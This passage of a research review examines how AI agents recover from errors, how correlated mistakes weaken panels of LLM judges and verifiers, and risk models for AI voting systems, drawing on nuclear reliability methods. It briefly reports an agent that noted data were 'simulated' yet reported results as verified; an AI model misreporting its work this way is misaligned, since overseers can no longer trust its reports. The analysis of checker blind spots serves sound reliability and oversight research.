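A model can also correct an error while it is still writing. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that altered one step of a model's reasoning and made the model continue from there. The model corrected the error 27% of the time. In another 45% of cases it reached the right answer without dealing with the error, and in 28% it gave a wrong answer. A simpler scoring method put the share of wrong answers at 43%. The non-recovery probability was therefore between about 0.3 and 0.4, but only for questions the model had already answered correctly on its own. A model that makes an error through its own misunderstanding is less likely to find it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside feedback.

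The evidence from working agents is similar. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and language models then judged whether the agent had noticed it. After a first mistake, the agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. It noticed the mistake without an error message in about one run in seven.

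Noticing a mistake was neither necessary nor sufficient for recovery. Programming agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages led them back to the faulty code. Agents on general computer tasks usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. They had less feedback on whether a correction had worked. EPRI's rule that an operator's self-review needs a second cue would suit these agents.

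### Does one wrong step cause the next?

For programming and computer use, Rahman and colleagues also had a label for every step.

| Type of task | Next step wrong, after a correct step | Next step wrong, after a wrong step | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.0% | 40.4% | 0.37 |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 0.53 |

The last column is the difference between the two rates. If the overall error rate stays constant, this difference equals the correlation between errors at neighbouring steps. On THERP's scale, programming falls between moderate and high dependence, and computer use is slightly above high.

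These figures don't show how much of the dependence is dynamic. Suppose that steps within a run never affected each other, but that agents got half of their steps wrong in 8% of runs and 1% of their steps wrong in the rest. The next step would then be wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 41% of the time after a wrong one, which almost exactly matches the rates in programming. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could therefore produce the whole pattern.

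Lee's *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing runs with the same model and task. When an agent's action departed from the usual route, its next action was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. Together with the planted errors, this is good evidence that some of the dependence is dynamic, but nobody has measured how much of it is dynamic in ordinary work.

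### What happened in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues studied what happens between an agent's first serious error and the end of the run. They took 95 failed runs from two public collections and traced each failure back to the earliest error that led to it. Nearly all the runs were by teams of agents answering questions.

Half of these errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. In 68 runs (72%), the text contained evidence against the error before the run failed. No agent mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on, so it went unused in 88% of the 68 runs. In one run, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The crew at Three Mile Island also dismissed evidence, in their case a hot pipe, but they had an explanation for it.

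An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the faulty information or plan. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the underlying belief.

That last result is less striking than it sounds because the study included only failed runs. An agent that completely removed its error would often have succeeded, so its run would have been left out. This selection also inflates the share of runs in which agents ignored the evidence. We can't use the study to estimate how often agents recover, whereas the 30.5% found by Rahman and colleagues comes from both successful and failed runs.

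Anthropic's Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and no human checked a sample of it. For 88 runs, Wang and colleagues could compare the step Claude chose with an existing human label for the decisive mistake. The two were within one step in 59% of these runs. When they differed, Claude usually chose the earlier step, which is reasonable because it was looking for where the error began, while the human label marked the step that settled the outcome. Judging whether a piece of evidence contradicted the error is harder than locating the error, and a reader who knows that the run failed can more easily overstate the contradiction.

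Some runs also ended for causes unrelated to the agents' reasoning. In one set of 58 runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent in 26. In 25 of those, the software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. These agents might have recovered if they could have continued.

The annotator judged that returning the agent to a saved state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

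### A model with recovery

In the simplest model of a long task, an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before. The chance of getting all N steps right is then p^N. This chance falls below one half at 69 steps if accuracy per step is 99%, and at 693 steps if it is 99.9%.

Self-conditioning does not change this calculation, because the chance of a flawless run depends only on the agent's error rate before its first mistake. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step until its first mistake has a 50% chance of 69 flawless steps, whether its accuracy afterward is 98% or 10%. Accuracy after a mistake matters only if the agent can still complete the task.

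Wang and colleagues therefore describe a model with three states. A run is clean, contaminated by an uncorrected error, or irreversibly failed. At each step:

- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q
- a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r
- a contaminated run fails with probability b.

The values q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 are illustrative, not measured. A contaminated run eventually recovers or fails, and the probability that it fails before recovering is b/(r + b). The table gives the results after 100 steps for a run that starts clean.

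| Chance of recovery per step, r | Non-recovery probability | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 44% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 64% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 77% | 73% |

If the agent cannot recover from errors, halving the rate of new errors from 0.03 to 0.015 would raise the share of runs that have not failed from 11% to 31%. Giving the agent a one-in-20 chance of recovery at each step would raise it by the same amount. A developer who can't make the agent more accurate might therefore get the same benefit from tests that reveal its errors.

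The model assumes that all errors are equally easy to correct. Suppose instead that half of them have a recovery rate of 0.25 and the other half, such as mistakes in the plan, have a rate of zero. Only 26% of runs would then avoid failure for 100 steps, but an analyst who used the average rate of 0.125 for every error would predict 49%. Nuclear analysts make the same mistake when they reduce a total error probability to account for recovery, even though the total includes errors the reviewer can't detect.

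### Whether failure rates rise or fall during a task

Some researchers have concluded from METR's data that agents become more reliable as a task goes on, the opposite of what we might expect if errors accumulate. METR measures how an agent's success rate varies with the time a person would need for the task. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* treats this relationship as a survival curve, like those for patients after a diagnosis. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next minute.

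Ord once suggested that this rate was constant, but in February 2026 accepted a new analysis using the formula:

chance of success = exp[−(t/s)^k]

Here t is the length of the task and s sets the overall scale. The hazard rate is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is lower, and rises if k is higher. The analysis estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves can't establish a falling failure rate. Suppose agents fail at a constant 1% per minute on half of all tasks and 10% per minute on the other half, and that tasks of every length include the same mix. The combined curve's hazard rate would start at 5.5% per minute and fall to 1.6% after 30 minutes without any agent becoming more reliable, because most of the runs still going would be on the easier tasks.

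Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. According to figures from Merlet Echavarría, the task length at which an agent has an even chance of success is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter if the agent must succeed on four runs out of four rather than on a single run. In Zhao's model, k = 0.6 would make it about ten times shorter. The observed ratio implies a k of about 1.6, and therefore a rising hazard rate.

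That conclusion assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open reasoning models. Each time, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. We therefore can't infer from final results alone whether agents become more or less reliable as they work.

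The same caution applies to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which attributes steep declines in some models to errors that persist from step to step. Average success across its ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones. If long tasks are four times the length of short ones, as in the paper's worked example, a constant error rate would have reduced success to about 34%, so the average decline was less steep than that baseline.

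Scores for individual steps give more direct evidence. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on artificial tasks. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. Some of the later errors could be earlier ones carried forward. In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, the share of mistakes that were new rather than consequences of earlier ones fell from 58% in the first third to 39% in the last.

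Mittal also found that shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks grew longer, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that it helped. Shortening the history removes useful information along with the errors, but Sinha and colleagues' task was to keep a running total, which requires very little of that information.

Dependence between neighbouring steps is not enough to explain a long decline in accuracy. If each step depended only on the one before, with the programming error rates of 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after an error, the overall error rate would rise from 3.0% on the first step and level off at 4.8%, with about 95% of the rise in the next three steps. For accuracy to keep falling over a long run, the effects of errors must last much longer than one step, or later steps must be harder.

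## Language models checking other models' answers

When an agent overlooks its own mistake, another model may catch it. Developers often have one language model judge another's work, or take a vote among several, because model judges are cheap and fast. Researchers have studied these judges in two situations. In the simpler one, several models judge the same fixed statements, which none of them wrote. In the other, a model judges an answer that it or another model produced.

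### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the model had to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" neither implies nor contradicts "The man is a professional musician". A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human label.

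The nine judges' error rates ranged from 28 to 36%, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine were right on 290 pairs and wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong on about one pair in 25,000.

By the same effective-votes formula as for repeated samples, the nine judges are worth about two independent ones:

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The formula comes from survey statistics. If one vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. A correlation of r between votes raises this to v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. Here r is 0.391, so the average of these nine votes varies as much as the average of 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the equivalent number of independent votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

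The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same patterns of error would have been right on about 94%. Giving the more accurate judges extra weight hardly helped.

A correlation of 0.39 falls between moderate (0.14) and high (0.5) dependence on THERP's scale. The correlation equals the degree of dependence only if the two judges have the same error rate, which is nearly true here. For the most unequal pair, with error rates of 28.2% and 35.6%, a correlation of 0.39 would give a degree of dependence of 0.33 or 0.46, depending on which judge we treat as the first. Both are still between moderate and high.

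When one judge is wrong, a second is therefore wrong about 59% of the time. If each error depended only on the one before, as in THERP's rule, all nine judges would be wrong on about 5 pairs in 1,000, but the actual rate was ten times higher.

The earlier model of repeated samples, in which errors are correlated only because some items are harder than others, fits much better. If the pairs' error rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with the observed average and correlation, all nine judges should be wrong on 47 pairs and right on 288. In this model, a third judge is wrong 70% of the time when the first two are wrong, and a ninth is wrong 89% of the time when the first eight are. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses the same kind of model for panels of repeated samples and predicts their accuracy to within two percentage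 points.

Kohli attributes at most 14% of the panel's shortfall on this test to difficulty, but measures difficulty by how much people disagreed about a pair. Most models can still misjudge a pair that people find easy. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

Ten people were worth 5.8 votes by the same formula. This comparison is biased in people's favor, because a mistake that most of them share is counted as the right answer.

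Agreement among all nine judges was also weaker evidence than it looked. They gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 9% of those labels were wrong. All nine were also wrong on another 22 pairs, but they did not all choose the same label, so their disagreement would have been a warning.

### False agreement

If the only possible verdicts are true and false, two wrong judges always agree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this case with 15 open-weight models and five sets of claims. False agreement means that two judges both accept the same false claim, so that comparing them reveals nothing. If they accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, then:

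false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap we would expect from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The error rates also set limits, whatever the correlation:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ false agreement ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Two judges can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. They can share none, unless errors are so common that some have to overlap. If each judge accepts 60% of false claims, for example, their errors must overlap on at least 20% of those claims.

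Gorbett and colleagues give the example of one model that accepts 10% of false claims and another that accepts 5%. Both models accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time if they are not. The table adds two values in between.

| Error correlation | Both accept a false claim | Share of the 10% model's errors that the 5% model misses | Share of the 5% model's errors that the 10% model misses |
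|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 22% | 44% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 29% | 57% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 50% | 100% |

The more accurate model always catches at least half of the other's errors. The less accurate model might catch none of the better one's.

### Judges from different model families

Using models from different developers may do little to stop them from making the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to read a verdict on a claim from each model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the claim. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

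One reason is that only about half of the false agreement came from correlation. With the first classifier, and only families with more than one model compared, the part due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8%, while the part that independent errors would produce rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. The gain was small compared with the differences between individual pairs of models, whose false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

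This conclusion depends on the error rates, which averaged around 20%. If two models each accepted only 1% of false claims, nearly all of their false agreement would come from correlation. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would then cut false agreement from 0.37% to 0.27% of false claims, a reduction of more than a quarter. Pairing models from different families would therefore reduce false agreement by a larger proportion when the judges are accurate, provided it lowered their correlation by as much.

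A second model might not catch the first model's mistakes, because more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice test and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on the first test and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

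On the first test, wrong answers matched about 2 percentage points more often if the models had the same developer, and about 14 points more often if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second test, the corresponding differences were 7 and 5 points. This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so we can't convert it into a degree of dependence. Accurate models may choose the same wrong answers partly because the questions they still get wrong have one especially tempting wrong option.

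A language model can misjudge other models' answers when it makes the same errors they do. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This method overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, particularly those from the same developer, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever it matched the judge's own.

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used a larger panel to check statements about products for sale online, such as whether a laptop stand is silver. They ran seven models from different developers with three prompts each, making 21 judges. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

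| Relationship between two judges | Error correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, repeated samples | 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3, 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax | *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* |
| Same model, different prompts | 0.53 | Scarinci and colleagues |
| Different models, same developer | 0.44 | Kohli |
| Different developers | 0.39 | Kohli |
| Different developers | 0.34 | Scarinci and colleagues |

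The tasks differ, so the values are strictly comparable only within one source. Still, changing the model seems to lower the correlation more than changing the prompt does, and switching to a different developer's model adds little. Each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Correlations can be lower than those in the table. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided as much information as 3.5 independent votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.2.

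A panel worth only 2.6 votes can still be useful. The 21 judges together reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Three judges from different developers averaged 91.8%, while three prompts for one model averaged 89.9%. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 89% of the reference labels without review because the panel's majority agreed with them, which somewhat inflates the panel's score. An expert who audited 400 of those labels overturned 3%.

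### What contradictions can reveal

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues detected some of it without knowing this. They paired each claim with its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, and asked models about each separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both must share an error.

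The method misses consistent errors. If "smaller" is correct, a model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is wrong about both, but its answers don't conflict. In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of these they also both accept the true claim, so the check proves that false agreement is at least 6%. It can't distinguish the other four errors from agreement on the truth.

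For the models' written answers, contradictions exposed 71 to 98% of the false agreement, depending on the set of claims. Much of this came from the models' tendency to say yes to everything, and the share fell to between 30 and 78% after Gorbett and colleagues corrected for it. A judge trained to answer consistently would contradict itself less often, so the check would reveal less about it even if it were wrong just as often. The crew at Three Mile Island acted consistently in this sense, because everything they did fitted a false belief.

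### Judging an answer that a model has produced

False claims in a test set are like faults planted by an examiner, whereas a model's wrong answer was plausible enough for at least one model to produce and may come with a persuasive argument. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when models check such answers, but they did not test this.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied how language models check answers, using 37 open models and nine kinds of problem. Each checker saw a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them, and judged the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers measured how much more often the accepted answers were right than the answers overall, and called this difference the verifier gain.

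Suppose a model answers 60% of problems correctly and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers. If the checker also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones, only 66% are right, a gain of 6 points. The share of wrong answers that the checker accepts is the non-recovery probability.

Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when a model from another family checked them. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

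Self-checking may be weak partly because models already check their work while writing a solution, so a second check by the same model finds few new errors. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its solutions and the DeepSeek models did so in 73%, compared with 1 to 2% for two older families.

Checkers also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. A checker usually has to know a fact to verify it, but it can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits, even when solving the puzzle takes a long search.

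### Whether models favour their own answers

A model might also accept its own wrong answers because it is biased toward its own work. This bias is hard to establish, since a good model often picks its own answer because that answer is right. Looking only at its wrong answers doesn't solve the problem, because those come from questions that are hard for the model, where its judgments may also be guesses.

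Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations. They measured how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer to a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers 35% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 29% of the time, so preference for its own work accounted for only 6.5 percentage points of the 35%.

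Across 16 models and nine sets of questions, uncertainty accounted for an average of 90% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant, but some real preference remained. Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers to open-ended requests by 23 points more than it favoured other models' inferior answers.

Other results are mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to choose between answers of nearly equal quality. According to the summary in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models'. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human raters and with unrelated judges, and found that most judges favoured answers from their own model or family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation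 of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias remained when judges marked code against specific criteria, even after allowing for how familiar the text was to them.

In a risk estimate, an error that a judge misses through ignorance counts as much as one it misses through bias, but the remedies differ. A developer can replace a biased judge with an equally able model from elsewhere. If the judge cannot tell which answer is right, the replacement has to be better at that kind of question or have another way to find out.

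### Checkers with outside evidence

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small models from different developers judge short factual claims, some of which had a wrong number or name. The models judged each claim twice, once from memory and once alongside a trusted reference text.

From memory, the judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.39. All three accepted 15.9% of the claims with a wrong number, compared with about 5% if their errors had been independent, and 3.1% of those with a wrong name. With the reference, they never all accepted the same false claim, and the correlation fell to zero. (These figures cover only false claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, could detect.)

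Most of these claims directly contradicted a sentence in the reference, so the task became a simple comparison. On scientific claims, which were a harder test, all three judges accepted 10 of 190 false claims without a reference and none with one. Their remaining errors were still correlated, at 0.25 when they saw only the relevant sentences and 0.11 when they saw the whole abstract.

The evidence has to be relevant. Zhou and Lin tested a basic keyword search that found a relevant sentence for only 30% of the false scientific claims. The panel's false acceptances still fell from 21% to under 2%, but its acceptance of true claims also fell, from 60% to 30%. Much of the apparent improvement came from rejecting more claims, whether true or false.

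A reference can even make a judge worse. The panel accepted 1.3% of the self-contradictory false claims when judging from memory, but 13.8% when given a reference. Perhaps the judges compared each claim with the text and paid less attention to whether it made sense.

Software can provide a different kind of evidence by running or inspecting the work. For example, it can check a saved file, which may be wrong even when a screenshot looks right. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of deciding whether an agent had completed a task on a computer. A language model that studied the agent's actions and screenshots agreed with human judges on 95 of 120 tasks, while a program that read the application's state agreed with them on 113.

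Models can also use such programs as tools. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 small programs that tested its draft answers, and the model's accuracy rose on all four sets of tasks, by up to 17 percentage points. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), letting a checker run Python code improved its results on two sets of mathematics problems. Even without Python, the checker was substantially better than the basic model, so part of the overall gain came from checking more methodically.

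Running a test is an independent check on a program only if the test's content is also independent. If a model misreads a request and then writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass every test and still do the wrong thing, because the tests contain the same misunderstanding. This can happen even when the computer runs the tests correctly.

### When a checker earns credit

A model that checks another model's answers should be judged by the share of that particular model's errors it misses, just as a colleague who checks an operator's valves should be judged by the share of that operator's errors the colleague misses. The checker's general accuracy and its agreement with other judges are not substitutes for this figure. The share of correct answers it rejects also matters, because a checker that rejects everything misses no errors. A second checker should be credited only for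 catching errors that the first one missed.

Before testing, the best reasons to expect a low non-recovery probability are that the checker has evidence the worker did not use, or that the answer is much easier to check than to produce. It is a weak reason that the checker comes from a different developer. Testing requires real errors made by the worker, but not always many. If a checker catches all of 29 typical errors, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten errors of that kind.

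## A risk model of three AI models that vote on chemical hazards

A risk model can use the measured failure rate of each AI model to estimate how often the whole system fails. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this for software that looks up a chemical's official hazard statements.

The software finds the chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, captures it as images, and has a language model read off the hazard codes. The study tested only the reading step, using saved pages. It used three models: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that a company could run on its own computers. Each model read the pages ten times for each of nine substances, including acetone and nicotine. An answer was correct only if it listed exactly the agency's codes. A voting step then kept every code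 that at least two models had reported.

### A vote that can itself fail

Let F be the chance that at least two of the three models fail, and v the chance that the voting step fails. Then:

chance that the system fails = v + (1 − v)F

However many models vote, the system can't fail less often than v.

To calculate F, Tunctürk and colleagues adapted the beta factor used for identical pumps. They attribute a fraction γ of the best model's failure probability to a shared cause that makes all three models fail at once, and treat the remaining failures as independent. If the best model fails 2% of the time and γ is 0.5, all three fail from the shared cause 1% of the time.

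The table shows the estimated failure probabilities, assuming that 80% of requests concern substances with more than one hazard statement. The calculated vote uses v = 0.1% and γ = 0. The ranges show how the estimates vary with the starting assumptions and do not include sampling error.

| Configuration | Failed runs | Failure probability, each run a separate test | Failure probability, each substance one test |
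|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% | 0.4–34% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% | 12–42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 90 | 34–38% | 33–56% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6–6.2% | 5–41% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% | 0.4–32% or 12–40%, depending on how the one failure counts |

The vote protects against the weakest model's errors but does not clearly beat the best model. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, so outvoting it could only introduce errors. Even if all errors were independent, voting with the other two models would help only if the best model failed on more than about 8% of the substances with several hazard statements. Voting would help much more if three models each failed independently 10% of the time, because the vote would then fail only 2.8% of the time.

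The vote corrected 36 of the 37 wrong answers. The only failure occurred when a server error removed Gemini's answer. A fallback rule then required the two remaining models to agree on every code, and Qwen left one out. The risk model did not include this rule.

### What happens when each parameter rises

| Shared-cause fraction, γ | Voting step never fails | Fails 0.1% of the time | Fails 5% of the time | Fails 10% of the time |
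|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5–6.1% | 3.6–6.2% | 8.3–10.8% | 13.1–15.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.5–6.5% | 3.6–6.6% | 8.3–11.2% | 13.1–15.9% |
| 1 | 3.5–7.1% | 3.6–7.2% | 8.3–11.8% | 13.1–16.4% |

If the voting step fails 5% of the time, the vote is hardly better than Gemini alone. By contrast, raising γ from 0 to 1 adds only about one percentage point to the upper estimate.

Shared causes could still matter. In this risk model, the shared part of the failure probability can't exceed the best AI model's failure probability, which is close to zero. The risk model therefore can't represent a cause that makes Gemini and Qwen fail but not GPT-5-mini, although those two failing together is the main threat to the vote. At their observed failure rates, the vote would fail about 3.5% of the time if their errors were independent, and 8.1% if Qwen failed every time Gemini did. Giving each pair of AI models its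 own shared cause would let the risk model represent these joint failures.

### Nine substances are not 270 tests

Qwen failed all ten runs on three substances and none on the other six. All seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance. Repeated runs therefore added little information, and Tunctürk and colleagues put the number of effectively independent tests somewhere between 9 and 267. (They excluded three of the 270 calls because of server errors.)

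The difference matters most for GPT-5-mini, which didn't fail in any of its 90 runs. If the runs were independent, we could be 95% confident that it fails less than 3.3% of the time. If only the nine substances count as independent tests, that limit rises to 28%. The ranges in the last column of the first table also overlap too much for the study to establish whether the vote or the best model is more reliable.

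It also cannot measure the dependence between models. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, they should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. However, Gemini failed on one of the seven substances with several hazard statements and Qwen failed on three, so by chance alone they would fail on different substances four times in seven.

### Other attempts to model AI failures this way

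Few other researchers have quantified such a model. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, propose combining human reliability analysis with standard engineering measures such as the average time between failures, and set out a research agenda. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, list how to include AI in the calculations as an unsolved problem. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, connect the weaknesses of AI agents to known types of human error.

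*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) identifies six ways groups of agents can fail. In one, agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. In another, agents reinforce each other's errors and reach a false consensus. Both are forms of dependence. The report describes ways to investigate them but doesn't give probabilities for a fault tree.

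Nuclear specialists have mostly considered the person working with the AI. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) argues that existing methods can still analyse the human role, but leaves open whether to analyse the AI separately or together with the human as one system. In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri apply a nuclear method to the pilots in a Boeing 737 MAX crash and leave AI error probabilities to future work.

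*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) treats the human and AI together and counts a failure only when both miss the same hazard. In its example, a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI assistant finds 70%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 6% of hazards. At THERP's high level of dependence, that share would be 13%.

*TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) works in the opposite direction, using language-model agents to simulate crews of human operators. If copies of one model play every operator, the simulated operators may share more errors than real ones would.

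### The nuclear factors, one by one

SPAR-H assigns dependence according to crew, time, location and cues, and IDHEAS-DEP also considers shared procedures. Each has a possible counterpart in AI systems.

| Nuclear factor | Possible AI counterpart | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Same crew | Same weights (the numbers set by training) | Supported, although "crew" also implies a shared memory |
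| Close in time | Same context (the text the model can see) | Time itself fails as a factor; evidence supports an effect of context |
| Same location | Same source documents | An analogy, but shared documents are a real common cause |
| Same procedure | Same instructions | Supported for programming |
| New cues | New outside evidence | Supported if the evidence is relevant and the model uses it |

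The pipeline is a simple test of the time factor. SPAR-H would count two runs of Qwen on the same page, minutes apart, as the same crew, close in time and in the same location. The table would give complete dependence, which matches what happened. If the second run came a week later, with no new cues, the table would give high dependence instead. But a delay alone does not change how Qwen reads the page. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, points out that a new session has no memory of an earlier one, whether a second or a year has passed. A delay can matter only if something else changes, such as the page or the model version.

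Members of a crew share both training and a memory of what just happened. We can separate these in AI systems, because two fresh sessions of one model have the same weights but different contexts.

There is good evidence that shared weights make failures less independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but 27% when all three programs came from one model. Using different prompts instead of the same one made little difference (44% compared with 41%).

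Pairing a model with a person can reduce shared errors further. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026), one task was to write a program that decides whether one number divides the factorial of another. Among programs that failed on average once in 100,000 tests, two human-written programs failed together 212 times less often than a single program did. The factor was 119 for two model-written programs and 407 for one of each. Such large factors can depend on a few remaining faults, so the ranking of the pairs is more informative than the exact values.

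The evidence on shared context is mixed. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the reviews by combining the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%, but the first review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the fresh one. The fresh and second reviews also differed in language, so context may not explain the whole gap. The running-total experiment, which changed only the errors in a model's history, gives stronger evidence that context matters.

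Two AI reviewers may run on different continents and still consult the same faulty database, so their locations can mislead an analyst about whether they are independent. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, propose counting the smallest number of underlying faults that could affect enough reviewers to get an unsafe action approved. If an action needs three approvals out of five and three reviewers use the same outdated data feed, the count is one. Adding reviewers without raising the number of required approvals can't increase this count. Replacing the models doesn't help if the new ones read the same feed.

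He and Yu tested the idea with simulated reviewers whose failures followed programmed rules, so their work doesn't show how often real models would accept bad data. But the reasoning applies to the chemical pipeline, where all three models may miss the same code if the capture step cuts off part of a page. The chemical study used saved pages, so it didn't test the steps that find and capture them.

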